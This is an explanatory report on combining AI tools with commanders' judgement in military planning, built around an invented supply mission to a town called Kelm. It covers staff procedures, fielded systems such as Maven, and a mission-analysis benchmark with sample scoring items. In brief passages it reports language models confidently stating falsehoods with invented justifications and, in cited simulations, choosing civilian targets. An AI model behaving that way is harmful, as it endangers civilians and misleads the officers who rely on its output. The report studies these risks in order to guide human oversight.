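# Combining AI and Commanders' Judgement in Military Planning

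## How military plans are made and where AI enters

In military planning, a headquarters turns an order from above into orders for the units below it. The commander has legal authority over the force and answers for what it does. The staff, a group of officers and soldiers, gathers information for the commander, works out options and writes the orders. Armies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) software that reads reports, suggests routes and drafts plans, while the commander still makes the decision.

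### Commanders and staffs

Commanders have staffs because no one person can take in everything that bears on an operation. A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, has to keep track of the enemy, the weather, its fuel and ammunition, its wounded, its radios, nearby civilians and the law. Separate staff sections follow each of these, and a chief of staff (an executive officer in smaller units) coordinates their work. The commander makes the final decision. The introduction to the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook for staff officers, describes long hours, a great deal of caffeine, and hard work that "a commander's instinct" then reverses.

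Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its field. A useful estimate explains what the figures mean and recommends action. In the Army's example, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough for only 24 more hours of manoeuvre. The logistics officer should therefore ask for another 400,000 gallons and propose a line beyond which units will not advance in case the fuel does not arrive. An article in the Small Wars Journal (2025) complains that many staffs give commanders raw data without the analysis they need to make a decision.

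Military planning suffers partly from inexperience. In *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, Scott (2024) describes battalion staffs where many planners are young and the senior officers have rarely taught anyone to plan. Experienced planners also miss things. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025) recalls a rehearsal in Germany for a night attack in which four companies were to use the same road. When the commander asked for final questions at the end, a company commander asked which company went first, and nobody had decided.

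### An invented mission: the road to Kelm

Floods and fighting have cut off Kelm, an imaginary town of 20,000 people. Its hospital has generator fuel until noon on Thursday. At noon on Monday a division orders one of its brigades to open a supply route before the fuel runs out.

Two roads lead to the town. The river road is paved, runs for 40 kilometres and crosses one bridge, which the flood may have weakened. The hill road is 65 kilometres of narrow gravel through several villages. Scouts last saw about a hundred enemy fighters near the bridge on Saturday. Years ago, the brigade commander opened a similar road by rushing a bridge before the enemy could mine it.

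### The seven steps

The US Army plans such an operation using the military decision-making process. The governing manual is Field Manual 5-0 of May 2022 (Kuczynski, 2023, *Military Decision-Making Process // Organizing and Conducting Planning*). The 2020 staff guide gives the detailed procedure.

| Step | What the staff produces | Where the commander speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | A planning timetable and a first warning order to subordinate units | Gives initial guidance and divides up the time |
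| 2. Mission analysis | A statement of the problem, the tasks, the limits, the assumptions and the unknowns | Approves the mission statement, states the intent and guides what follows |
| 3. Course-of-action development | Several possible plans, each with a sketch and a written statement | Picks, changes or rejects plans before further analysis |
| 4. Course-of-action analysis (usually a wargame) | Tested and amended plans, with a list of decisions that may arise later | May set the focus or join in |
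| 5. Comparison | A comparison against agreed criteria, and a recommendation | Hears the recommendation and questions it |
| 6. Approval | A further warning order based on the chosen plan | Chooses, and states how much risk is acceptable |
| 7. Orders | The full operation order | Approves the order |

The time available limits every other part of planning. Under the Army's rule, a headquarters uses at most a third of the time before an operation begins and leaves the rest to the units that must carry it out. If clearing the road to Kelm and driving the convoy takes a day, the operation must start by noon on Wednesday, 48 hours after the order came in. The brigade staff can use at most 16 of those hours, so that its battalions have at least 32.

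Mission analysis and the opening step together take about a third of the staff's share of the time, or roughly five hours. In mission analysis, the staff states the problem, its limits, its assumptions and what is still unknown before proposing plans. The Army's version has 18 substeps, according to a 2018 publication from NDU Press, the publishing house of the US National Defense University. The staff lists the tasks the division has set, such as opening the route by Thursday noon, and the unstated tasks that follow from them, such as inspecting the bridge and clearing mines. It also records constraints, for example a ban on artillery fire near the villages.

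It also separates facts from assumptions. Planners may adopt an assumption only if it is likely to be true and they cannot go on planning without it. Before engineers reach a river, for example, planners might assume that the bridge will bear a loaded fuel truck. The U.S. Army cautions staffs against assumptions that come from preconceptions, false historical analogies or wishful thinking, and adds that an unstated assumption often does more harm than a stated one that turns out false. Every later step builds on these facts and assumptions, so if the bridge cannot take the weight, a plan that relies on it is useless, however carefully it was wargamed. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) observes that early errors cause more and more trouble as planning goes on.

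While the staff works, the commander analyses the problem separately, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned recommends as a way to judge the staff's results quickly. The commander then approves a mission statement that sets out who does what, when, where and why. For Kelm it might read "Not later than noon on Thursday, the brigade secures a route to Kelm to allow fuel and medical supplies to reach the town." The commander's intent accompanies it. This is a few sentences on the purpose of the operation and the conditions that should hold at the end, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan breaks down. The commander's planning guidance can also name plans for the staff to examine and rule others out, so the commander's view of the problem shapes the options before the staff develops any.

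A course of action is one possible plan for carrying out the mission, complete enough for the staff to compare it with others. The Kelm staff might draw up three: seize the bridge and use the river road; guard the villages and use the hill road; or feint at the bridge while the trucks go through the hills. Each plan must pass five tests. The brigade must have the means to carry it out, the likely gain must justify the likely losses, and the plan must solve the problem lawfully. It must also differ in substance from the other plans and cover the operation from start to finish. Planners decide how many troops go where by starting with historical ratios, such as three attackers for each defender in a deliberate attack, and adjusting for morale, leadership and other things that are hard to measure. The Army calls such comparisons subjective at best.

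In the wargame, the staff talks or plays each plan through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win. A brigade's turn usually covers six to eight hours of the operation, so a day's operation needs at least three turns. According to the Army's planning figures, setting the scene takes 30 to 45 minutes, the first turn takes another 30 to 45, and each further turn takes 30. Three turns for each of the three Kelm plans would take between six and seven and a half hours. The staff has only about five hours for the wargame, the comparison and the commander's decision together, so it has to cut something, usually a plan or some of the turns.

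The staff compares the surviving plans by scoring them on criteria that the commander approved during mission analysis. Setting the criteria that early makes it harder to choose ones that favour a plan someone already likes. The scores can still mislead. If planners only rank two plans on fuel and casualties, a plan that saves one gallon of fuel but loses ten more soldiers ties with the other, because each ranks first on one criterion. The Army warns staffs about this problem and treats the scores as a starting point for discussion. The commander may accept the recommended plan, change it, or send the staff back to develop new ones. A plan whose risks might endanger the higher commander's mission also needs the higher commander's consent.

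Joint headquarters, which command forces from several services, follow a similar sequence of seven steps. In practice, staffs seldom go through the steps just once and in order. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a handbook on large-scale combat, describes divisions that run the process continuously through daily meetings. An update briefing serves as a small mission analysis, a working group develops options, and a short daily order amends the plan.

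When time is very short, the commander can tell the staff to develop a single course of action. The U.S. Army acknowledges that such a plan is often intuitive and relies on the commander's experience, and that the commander may wargame it mentally before the staff refines it. Time pressure therefore makes planning more dependent on the commander's experience and leaves less time to check it.

### The kinds of AI involved

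AI appeals to military headquarters because they have too much information, too few practised planners and too little time. In *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), Kase, Hung and colleagues, most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, wrote that coordinating a modern operation across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace was becoming difficult "to the point of humanly impossible". In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, writes that AI could speed up the process, provide more courses of action to choose from and lighten the mental load.

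An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information or recommend options that a person may accept or reject. The term covers several different techniques, which fail in different ways.

Optimisation software searches for the option that does best on a stated measure while staying within stated limits. Routing is a familiar example. The river road to Kelm takes two hours at 20 kilometres an hour, and the hill road takes five hours at 13 kilometres an hour. A program set to minimise driving time picks the river road. If a planner enters a weight limit for the bridge that is lower than the weight of a fuel truck, the program picks the hill road. It calculates correctly both times, but its answer depends on the limit the planner entered. Kase and colleagues reported that AI had some success on problems with few variables, such as allocating resources. They also showed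 a testbed in which software marked suggested routes on a map with layers for elevation, obstacles and lines of sight. They considered problems with several opponents and incomplete or conflicting information to be among those still unsolved in 2022.

A large language model is an AI system that has been trained on very large amounts of text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language. It suits the parts of staff work that involve reading and writing documents. An officer could give it the division's order and two hundred reports and ask for a list of tasks or a draft of the mission statement. Its prose reads equally well whether or not the content is correct, and a summary that left out the only engineer's report on the bridge would look no different from a complete one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that these models can also mislead users by stating false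 information confidently and making up justifications for it.

An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Most agents are language models connected to other tools. An agent asked for options for Kelm might read the order, look up both roads in a database, run the routing program, find that the bridge has no recent inspection, search the reports for one, and then write three courses of action. Agents save the most labour but also hide the most choices. In this example, the agent chose a figure for the bridge along the way, and an officer who sees only the finished plans may never learn which. Headquarters usually address this by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The usefulness of that approval depends on what the person can check in the time available.

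### Two ways to be misled

The commander's experience may mislead. People who decide under pressure rely on heuristics, which are simple rules or shortcuts, often learned from experience, for deciding without weighing all the information. Some are written down, such as the Army's three-to-one ratio, while others are personal, such as the Kelm commander's "Take the bridge before they mine it". Heuristics save time and are often right, and a staff with 16 hours could not work without them. A bias is an error in judgement that leans consistently in one direction. Anchoring, for example, means staying too close to the first answer or number seen. If the commander mentions the river road at noon on Monday, every later estimate may favour it, although this river has flooded and the one the commander remembers had not.

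The machine's advice can also be wrong, and people can mishandle it in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an officer at Kelm might send fuel trucks onto the bridge because the routing program gave no warning. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. The same officer might ignore a correct warning about the bridge because the program was wrong about a different one last week. Telling officers to trust the software more, or to trust it less, would reduce one error but make the other more likely.

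Experience and software sometimes fail on different problems, so each can catch the other's mistakes. A program does not tire at three in the morning, and a commander may know that the people in a certain village warn strangers about mines. But both draw on the past, so they can also fail on the same problem. Gallitelli points out that forecasts built on past experience cannot predict when or how an enemy will do something unconventional. CSET similarly notes that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, that data about war are scarce, and that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question like what the enemy will do next. Suppose the fighters have left the bridge and mined the hill road. A commander who remembers one bridge and a model trained on the records of other wars could agree and both be wrong, and their agreement would reassure the staff.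 Human-AI synergy, a result from people and AI together that is better than either achieves alone, requires that their errors differ and that somebody notices when they do.

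## Dividing staff work between people and AI

The brigade staff at Kelm has 16 hours, about two hundred reports to read, and software that can process them in minutes. For each task, the chief of staff can assign the work to the software, assign it to a person, or have the software produce a draft for a person to correct. This choice also determines who will be able to notice a mistake. It depends mainly on how much material there is, whether anyone can check the output, how serious an error would be, how much time remains, how much local or political knowledge the task needs, and who is accountable for the result.

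### The criteria

The easiest argument for using AI in staff work is the volume of material. When US special operations forces began planning for Afghanistan after 11 September 2001, they did not know how high the mountains were or which languages people spoke, and teams spent days collecting data, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and founding director of the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, remembers analysts spending 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. His figure, quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, is an advocate's rough estimate, but the complaint is common.

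However, more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse, according to work by the communication researchers Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis cited in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a US Army War College article. At Kelm, AI helps if it cuts two hundred reports down to the dozen that concern the bridge, but not much if it adds two hundred summaries to the pile.

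A task suits AI better when a person can check the output in far less time than it would take to do the work. A list of tasks drawn from the division's order is quick to check because an officer can compare it with the order. A summary of two hundred reports takes much longer, because the only sure way to find an omission is to read the reports, which would take one officer ten hours at three minutes each. To make checking easier, the staff can instead ask the AI to copy out every sentence that mentions a particular bridge, with the number of the report it came from. An officer can then quickly catch an invented sentence, though a missing one is still hard to spot.

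Predictions also vary in how easily the staff can check them. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from those that involve people, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. The staff can compare a forecast of the river's height with a gauge every hour, but must wait until the fighters act to check a forecast of what they will do.

Errors in some tasks do far more harm than errors in others, even when the tasks look alike on a screen. A misfiled report wastes a few minutes, whereas a wrong weight limit for a bridge could put a fuel truck in the river and block the only paved road. CSET therefore recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their staffs may use a system, and that they be ready to change its settings as the acceptable risk changes.

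Permission to use AI for a staff task should name the model as well as the task. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions. All three models tested sometimes picked civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. These rates are weak evidence about current planning software, because the models are old, Drinkall used them without any military adaptation, and the test concerned targeting. The gap between the models still suggests that a headquarters should review its division of labour when it replaces one model with another.

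When time is short, staffs have more reason to use AI for first drafts but less time to check them. CSET warns that people may rely too heavily on a system because it seems easy to use, especially in extreme situations when they are willing to take more risk. A staff is better placed if it decides in advance which outputs it will always check than if it decides when tired and rushed. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, warns that teams that depend on each other get out of sync if only some of them automate. If Kelm's intelligence section updates its map every ten minutes and the engineers report every six hours, a plan may combine the enemy's position at dawn with the state of the road the evening before.

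Some tasks need knowledge that nobody has written down. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, points out that the behaviour of the many parties to an operation depends heavily on context, and that a change in one part can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. An officer who has met the elders along a hill road may know, though no file records it, that they would let an aid convoy pass but not a column of armoured vehicles. Software can apply a political limit once someone states it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI work for NATO's version of the Maven software, explains in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that if a member country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the file can keep it out of the targeting screens.

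Finally, somebody must answer for the result. Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, describes a failed project to merge several streams of reporting into a new decision-support tool. A senior official ordered it in a memo signed days before leaving office, and the memo named no contacts. Offices passed the task around for weeks, and the finished design depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist. Canter thinks AI would have sent the task to the right office faster than people did. But AI could not have given the project someone responsible for it, and heavy automation would probably have made a bad idea look more official.

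Canter considers analysis the riskiest step to automate, and thinks officers should first work out the problem themselves, then use AI to break it into parts or attack the proposed answer. Otherwise they may be unable to explain a conclusion except by pointing to the model's text. Canter's evidence is personal experience in Washington offices. A brigade works to much tighter deadlines, but its commander will also ask how the staff reached its answer.

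The criteria often conflict. Time favours letting AI write the first warning order, since the battalions need it early, but an error in it would reach every unit. Here the ease of checking decides the matter: the order is a page long, and the chief of staff can read it in five minutes. For Kelm, the division of work might look like this:

| Task | What AI does | What people do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
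| Sort the reports | Groups them by place and subject | An analyst reads every report on the bridge | Large volume, and a misfiled report is easy to move |
| List the division's tasks | Drafts the list | The operations officer compares it with the order | Quick to check |
| Work out driving times | Calculates them for both roads | The logistics officer checks the distances and speeds | Simple arithmetic that depends on its inputs |
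| Decide whether the bridge will hold | Finds old drawings and inspections | Engineers inspect it and set the weight limit | An error could cost lives and close the road |
| Predict the fighters' next move | Collects sightings and suggests alternatives | The intelligence officer makes the assessment | Little data, and no way to check in advance |
| Negotiate with the villages | Prepares background notes | An officer meets the elders | Local knowledge, and promises the brigade must keep |
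| Write the first warning order | Drafts it | The chief of staff corrects and issues it | Little time, and a short text to check |
| Accept the risk to the convoy | Sets out the known risks | The commander decides | The commander answers for the losses |

Most rows split the task between people and AI. AI has some part even in the bridge inspection and the talks with the elders, but the answers there depend mainly on what a person observes firsthand.

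### A running estimate for Kelm

In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose introducing AI into a headquarters through the running estimate, which they call the basic unit of staff work. The logistics estimate at Kelm shows how that could work. If the town needs 20,000 gallons of fuel and each of the brigade's fuel trucks carries 2,500, the convoy needs eight trucks.

On Monday afternoon, the software collects vehicle returns, repair records and driver rosters from every unit. It counts 12 serviceable trucks, enough to carry 30,000 gallons, and flags that the returns for three of them are more than a day old. Based on this count alone, the staff would report no problem.

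The section chief phones about the three old returns and learns that two of the trucks are waiting for parts. The chief also knows that one company counts a truck as ready if it can drive around the vehicle park, so the chief would not send that company's two trucks over 65 kilometres of gravel. That leaves eight trucks, which is exactly enough.

This affects the choice of road, because if a truck breaks down, another must come back for a second load. Driving out, back and out again takes six hours by the river road and 15 by the hill road. The brigade has 24 hours for the whole operation, so a second trip through the hills would leave nine hours for clearing the route, loading the trucks and sleeping. The software can do this sum, but nothing would have prompted it to while its count was 12 trucks.

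The commander needs to hear very little of this: "We have eight reliable fuel trucks and need all eight. If we lose one on the hill road, we probably cannot replace its load by Thursday noon. I recommend asking the division for four more tonight." The vehicle list stays in the system in case the commander wants to question the number.

The software updates the estimate overnight, and the chief has set it to alert the duty officer if the count falls below eight. At two in the morning a mechanic reports a cracked axle, the count drops to seven, and the alert goes out. The software sends it only because the chief entered the four exclusions into the system. Had the chief mentioned them only at the briefing, the count would have gone from 12 to 11 and triggered no alert. Staff have to enter their corrections into the system, or the next update will undo them.

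### What headquarters now use

The Maven Smart System is the most widely used software of this kind in US headquarters. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. It shows data from many sources on one map, so staff no longer have to move information between systems by hand. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users. This estimate starts from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and assumes, as Palantir claims, that use doubles every six months. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget.

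Maven is best known for targeting, including in the war with Iran, but it also has planning functions. Palantir's documentation lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. The system's language-model tools let users build assistants for particular jobs and ask questions about documents they upload. In a 2023 demonstration of future features, Palantir showed an assistant proposing courses of action. The public record contains much more about how Maven finds targets than about how planners use it.

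NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a notice published in August, the system met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the alliance's operational command, and gained approval to run on NATO's classified network. It can use models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. The milestone concerns the software and its security, and does not show that staffs plan better with it.

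How NATO's staffs use the system is only partly public. In *Steadfast Deterrence*, a 2026 exercise, it automated the writing of exercise events and the opposing force's responses, which is work for exercise staff rather than operational planners. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO built and deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025. SIGNAL Media reports more than 10,000 users. About 550 people used it at the Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's headquarters in Norfolk, told Janes in March 2026 that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do.

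Some officers are avoiding AI. Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, says in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* that generals and admirals support the change while many colonels would rather keep using PowerPoint. David calls this thinking dangerous. Some of the reluctance may be habit, and some may come from people who are responsible for a briefing and want to know where its figures came from.

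Thunderforge is aimed more directly at planning. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners (DefenseScoop, 2025). The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The unit wanted the system to help develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments (Defense One, 2025). Drinkall adds that it should draft plans and orders and wargame courses of action automatically. These are all aims announced for a prototype, not results.

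Agent Network followed in June 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, which describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and the department promises testing and oversight as it fields them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the department also intends the agents to support operational planning under human supervision. By the criteria above, the case for using AI is strong for scanning but weaker for generating options, since a commander who gets options in seconds may need an hour to find the assumptions behind them.

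The Department of War launched ChatGPT Mil in August 2026 for the more ordinary job of helping with unclassified documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It runs on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had already reached 1.5 million users, a figure that covers every kind of office work. A brigade could use ChatGPT Mil to rewrite its guide to convoy procedures, but a real order to open the road to Kelm would almost certainly be classified, which would rule out using it. Canter expects AI to spread more slowly on classified networks, which have no outside connections and use different designs.

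At levels below these large headquarters, the U.S. Army is testing Next Generation Command and Control, which connects formerly separate systems through a shared data layer. In May 2026, the 4th Infantry Division tried it across the whole division in Colorado, under conditions that included cyberattack.

There is little evidence from outside the United States and NATO. Drinkall notes that Britain has tried training simulations based on language models and tools that combine intelligence from several sources. Citing research from 2019, Drinkall writes that China has made AI in military planning a national priority. This does not show which tasks Chinese staffs hand to software today. Drinkall studied American programmes because their contracts provide the most public evidence.

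### Twenty people and two thousand

Supporters of smaller staffs often rely on a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's effect on productivity.

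The corps achieved this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers practise finding possible targets, excluding unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to units and firing. The exercises start with simulations and end with live rounds at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged the programme by how efficiently it did this work. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched a development exercise in June 2023, but left out operational details of the system, so the published comparison gives no times, error rates or numbers of targets.

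The two headcounts may not cover the same thing, since one is the number of people in a cell and the other is the number of staff who supported one. The 2003 cell sat inside a large air operations centre and watched an area about 500 miles wide and 700 miles long, according to Orban's wartime account, *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. It could also draw on months of earlier intelligence work on Iraqi threats, targets and tactics, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* recounts. The corps also had help that its figure of 20 leaves out. At least 21 software companies worked on the system in 90-day cycles, and soldiers could ask its developers to improve an algorithm when changing weather made it less accurate, though developers might be harder to reach during a war.

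Even a perfectly matched count would measure targeting, which is a different job from planning. A targeting cell works through similar cases, each with known steps and a clear end. A planning staff has to work out which problem it faces, and may not learn for days whether it was right. If a cell of 20 at Kelm located all hundred fighters within an hour, it would still not know whether the bridge could carry a fuel truck or whether the hill villages would let one through. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will one day make a thousand good targeting decisions an hour. Split evenly among 20 people, that would give each person 72 seconds per decision, which might be enough to recognise a launcher in a picture but not to choose between two roads.

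The comparison does support the narrower claim that software can replace much of the work of finding, moving and matching information. Planning staffs also do a lot of this work.

### How small a staff can be

Benjamin Jensen, an international relations scholar and US Army reserve officer, argued for smaller military staffs in a Defense One article in August 2025. Jensen writes that Napoleon would recognise the structure of a modern staff, but that headquarters have grown to handle air, space and information as well as land. Each extra officer now adds less and needs more coordination. He argues that AI agents could take over routine tasks and allow smaller command posts that are harder to destroy.

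Richards and Arrington would cut staff more selectively, shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and keeping most of the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. The cuts would fall mainly on staff who combine intelligence and maintain running estimates. The remaining officers would be more expert on average, and a smaller headquarters could spread out more easily and give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. Their evidence includes a short Air Force experiment at Nellis, where software produced options much faster than human planners, though only after a contractor had prepared the data.

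Their proposal depends on being able to separate producing information from exercising judgement. In the Kelm estimate, collecting vehicle returns looks like producing information, and advising the commander looks like judgement. But the chief found two of the bad trucks by telephoning, a job that someone planning staff cuts might well have given to the software. The chief probably learned which company exaggerates its readiness by compiling such returns for years. The staff of 2035 will need section chiefs with the same knowledge, and Canter warns that too much automation weakens critical thinking. Battalion staffs are already short of trained planners.

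Making information easier to produce may also increase the need for coordination. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that armed forces have come to depend more on information systems over the past half-century while their coordination problems have grown. If each section at Kelm can issue a new estimate every few minutes, someone has to decide which version the plan will use. New posts would also offset some of those saved. Canter wants dedicated staff to check AI output and specialists to explain the tools to everyone else. CSET wants trained operators, regular certification of units and an officer in each unit responsible for AI incidents.

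Richards and Arrington take the objection about redundancy most seriously. A headquarters loses both network links and people. If Kelm's logistics section has six members, three can work each 12-hour shift, but with only two, each works alone, with nobody to question the software's count of trucks, and one casualty leaves half of every day uncovered. A small staff can also lose its AI model for reasons unrelated to the enemy. Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language tools until a contract dispute in 2026, after which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitting that the department had depended on one AI vendor and that connecting others to classified systems took a lot of work.

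Agents also may not be ready. Writing in September 2026, Canter still treats agents that can reliably turn plain instructions into finished staff products as a future development. Agents are improving fast, and this may be the first objection to be overcome. But better agents would not help a section whose network is down, and they could make the problem worse if the staff had stopped practising the work.

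The case for moving routine collection and updating to AI is therefore stronger than the case for removing the people who used to do it. Before removing them, a headquarters could give them the checking, the telephone calls and the visits to the bridge, and see how much time they have left. Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon test different staff designs at one headquarters. To test their main worry, the organisers would have to cut the network halfway through a planning cycle and take away a section chief without warning.

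## Mission analysis: what AI finds and what it misses

The Kelm staff has about five hours for mission analysis. In an experiment described in the Small Wars Journal, AI sped up the text-heavy parts of this work, but people still had to check the graphics, the realism and the final judgement. Students at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College have also used a language model for mission analysis, according to War on the Rocks.

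### What a good mission analysis contains

A mission analysis has to narrow the commander's options. Pitts, who teaches tactics at the US Army's staff college, complains that inexperienced staffs spend most of the step copying out what the commander already knows. A staff told to cross a river writes "conduct river crossing" in its task list. A better staff asks where the river is narrow enough to bridge, whether the banks are firm, and whether the crossing comes early or late in the advance. Pitts also wants the problem statement to name the hardest part of the mission and why it is hard. At Kelm it might read: "Given an uninspected bridge, fighters who may still be near it and only eight reliable trucks, how do we get 20,000 gallons of fuel to the town by Thursday noon?"

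The analysis also has to cover the decisions the commander will face and the information needed for each one. The Army calls this information the commander's critical information requirements. The main decision at Kelm is which road to use, and its deadline does not appear in any report. Suppose engineers need 12 hours to clear the hill road and the drive takes another five. The commander must then choose that road by 7 p.m. on Wednesday or the fuel will arrive late, and needs the engineers' verdict on the bridge before then.

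If the mission analysis leaves this out, the later steps are unlikely to put it back. Every sentence in the analysis is true, but nobody sends engineers to the bridge early. The staff writes one plan for each road and wargames the plans separately, without asking when the brigade could still switch roads. The engineers then condemn the bridge at 9 p.m. on Wednesday, and the trucks reach Kelm through the hills at 2 p.m. on Thursday, two hours after the generator stops.

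A commander who spots such a gap in an early briefing can send the staff back to work, but one who spots it at the rehearsal can only amend the order. Pitts watched an airborne battalion try to seize an airfield with a plan that covered the parachute drop in detail but then showed only a route to the airfield with a circle drawn around it. Staff college graduates had written the plan weeks earlier, and an experienced commander had approved it. The staff knew enough to write a better plan, but nobody had asked them what was missing. When Pitts asked them afterwards to draw the plan they wished they had used, they produced a much better one in 15 minutes.

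### How MA-Bench works

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often language models leave such gaps. It contains ten invented crises involving real places and countries. Each crisis comes as a packet of ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and running estimates, with a total length of roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. The packets are deliberately incomplete, and they include unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures.

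In one crisis, Gulf Guardian, the United States is protecting Cuban civilians without UN Security Council approval. The commander must also prepare contingency plans for regime change. A good analysis has to point out that these two tasks conflict, because any sign of planning for regime change would make protecting civilians look like a pretext for invasion.

Planning experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no test items for the ten crises. Most describe something a sound analysis should contain, and about an eighth describe specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The experts also sorted the items by whether a reader could find the answer in one document, would have to combine several facts, or would have to infer a judgement that no document states.

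For each crisis, each of the 20 models received the whole packet and wrote at least three briefs, each no longer than 3,000 words. The instructions named all twelve parts the brief should cover, including the information the commander needs and the main decision in the operation. Another language model, GPT-5.6, then graded every brief against the list of items without seeing the packet, and gave no partial credit.

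Each requirement carries a weight of 9 if it is critical, 5 if it is important and 2 if it is a useful detail. Mistakes cost 5 or 9 points. The score is:

(weight of requirements met − weight of mistakes made) ÷ total weight of all requirements

A perfect brief scores 1. A brief that meets no requirements and makes no listed mistakes scores 0, and a worse one can score below that. A small version for Kelm might look like this:

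| Item | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the deadline of Thursday noon | 9 | Met |
| Works out that the commander must choose a road by 7 p.m. on Wednesday | 9 | Missed |
| Reports that only eight fuel trucks are reliable | 5 | Met |
| Warns that the villages may let an aid convoy pass but not armoured vehicles | 5 | Missed |
| Mentions that the river could rise again | 2 | Met |
| Mistake: states as fact that the fighters are at the bridge | −5 | Made |

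The requirements total 30 points. The brief earns 16 and loses 5 for the mistake, so it scores 11/30, or 0.37. Without the mistake, it would have scored 16/30, or 0.53. The honest wording is "about a hundred fighters, last seen near the bridge on Saturday".

### What the models found and missed

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of all items right, including credit for mistakes it avoided, and met 59 percent of the requirements. Its weighted score was 0.57, ahead of Grok 4.6 at 0.54 and Claude Opus 5 at 0.51. The weakest model scored 0.30. Because the benchmark has only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so it can separate strong models from weak ones but cannot rank models with similar scores.

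Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled the results of 16 of the models to see where they failed. The models met 58 percent of requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer a judgement. All the models showed the same decline. Even the 58 percent is low, since the models left out about two in five answers that were stated in the documents they were given.

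The results also varied by part of the brief. The examples from Kelm show what each part covers.

| Part of the mission analysis | Example from Kelm | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | No artillery fire near the villages | 71.9% |
| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | The division wants supplies to reach the town | 66.2% |
| Restated mission | One sentence with who, what, when, where and why | 54.9% |
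| Known facts | The river road has one bridge | 49.0% |
| Surroundings and threat | The fighters could mine either road | 47.5% |
| Risk | One breakdown leaves the convoy short of fuel | 45.8% |
| Assumptions | The bridge will bear a loaded truck | 42.3% |
| Tasks | Inspect the bridge, though the order does not mention it | 41.5% |
| Forces and resources | Eight reliable trucks, all of them needed | 40.9% |
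| Objectives and criteria for comparing plans | Hours until fuel reaches the hospital | 39.1% |
| Decision points and places to watch | Choose a road by 7 p.m. on Wednesday | 38.0% |
| Information the commander needs | The engineers' verdict on the bridge | 30.7% |

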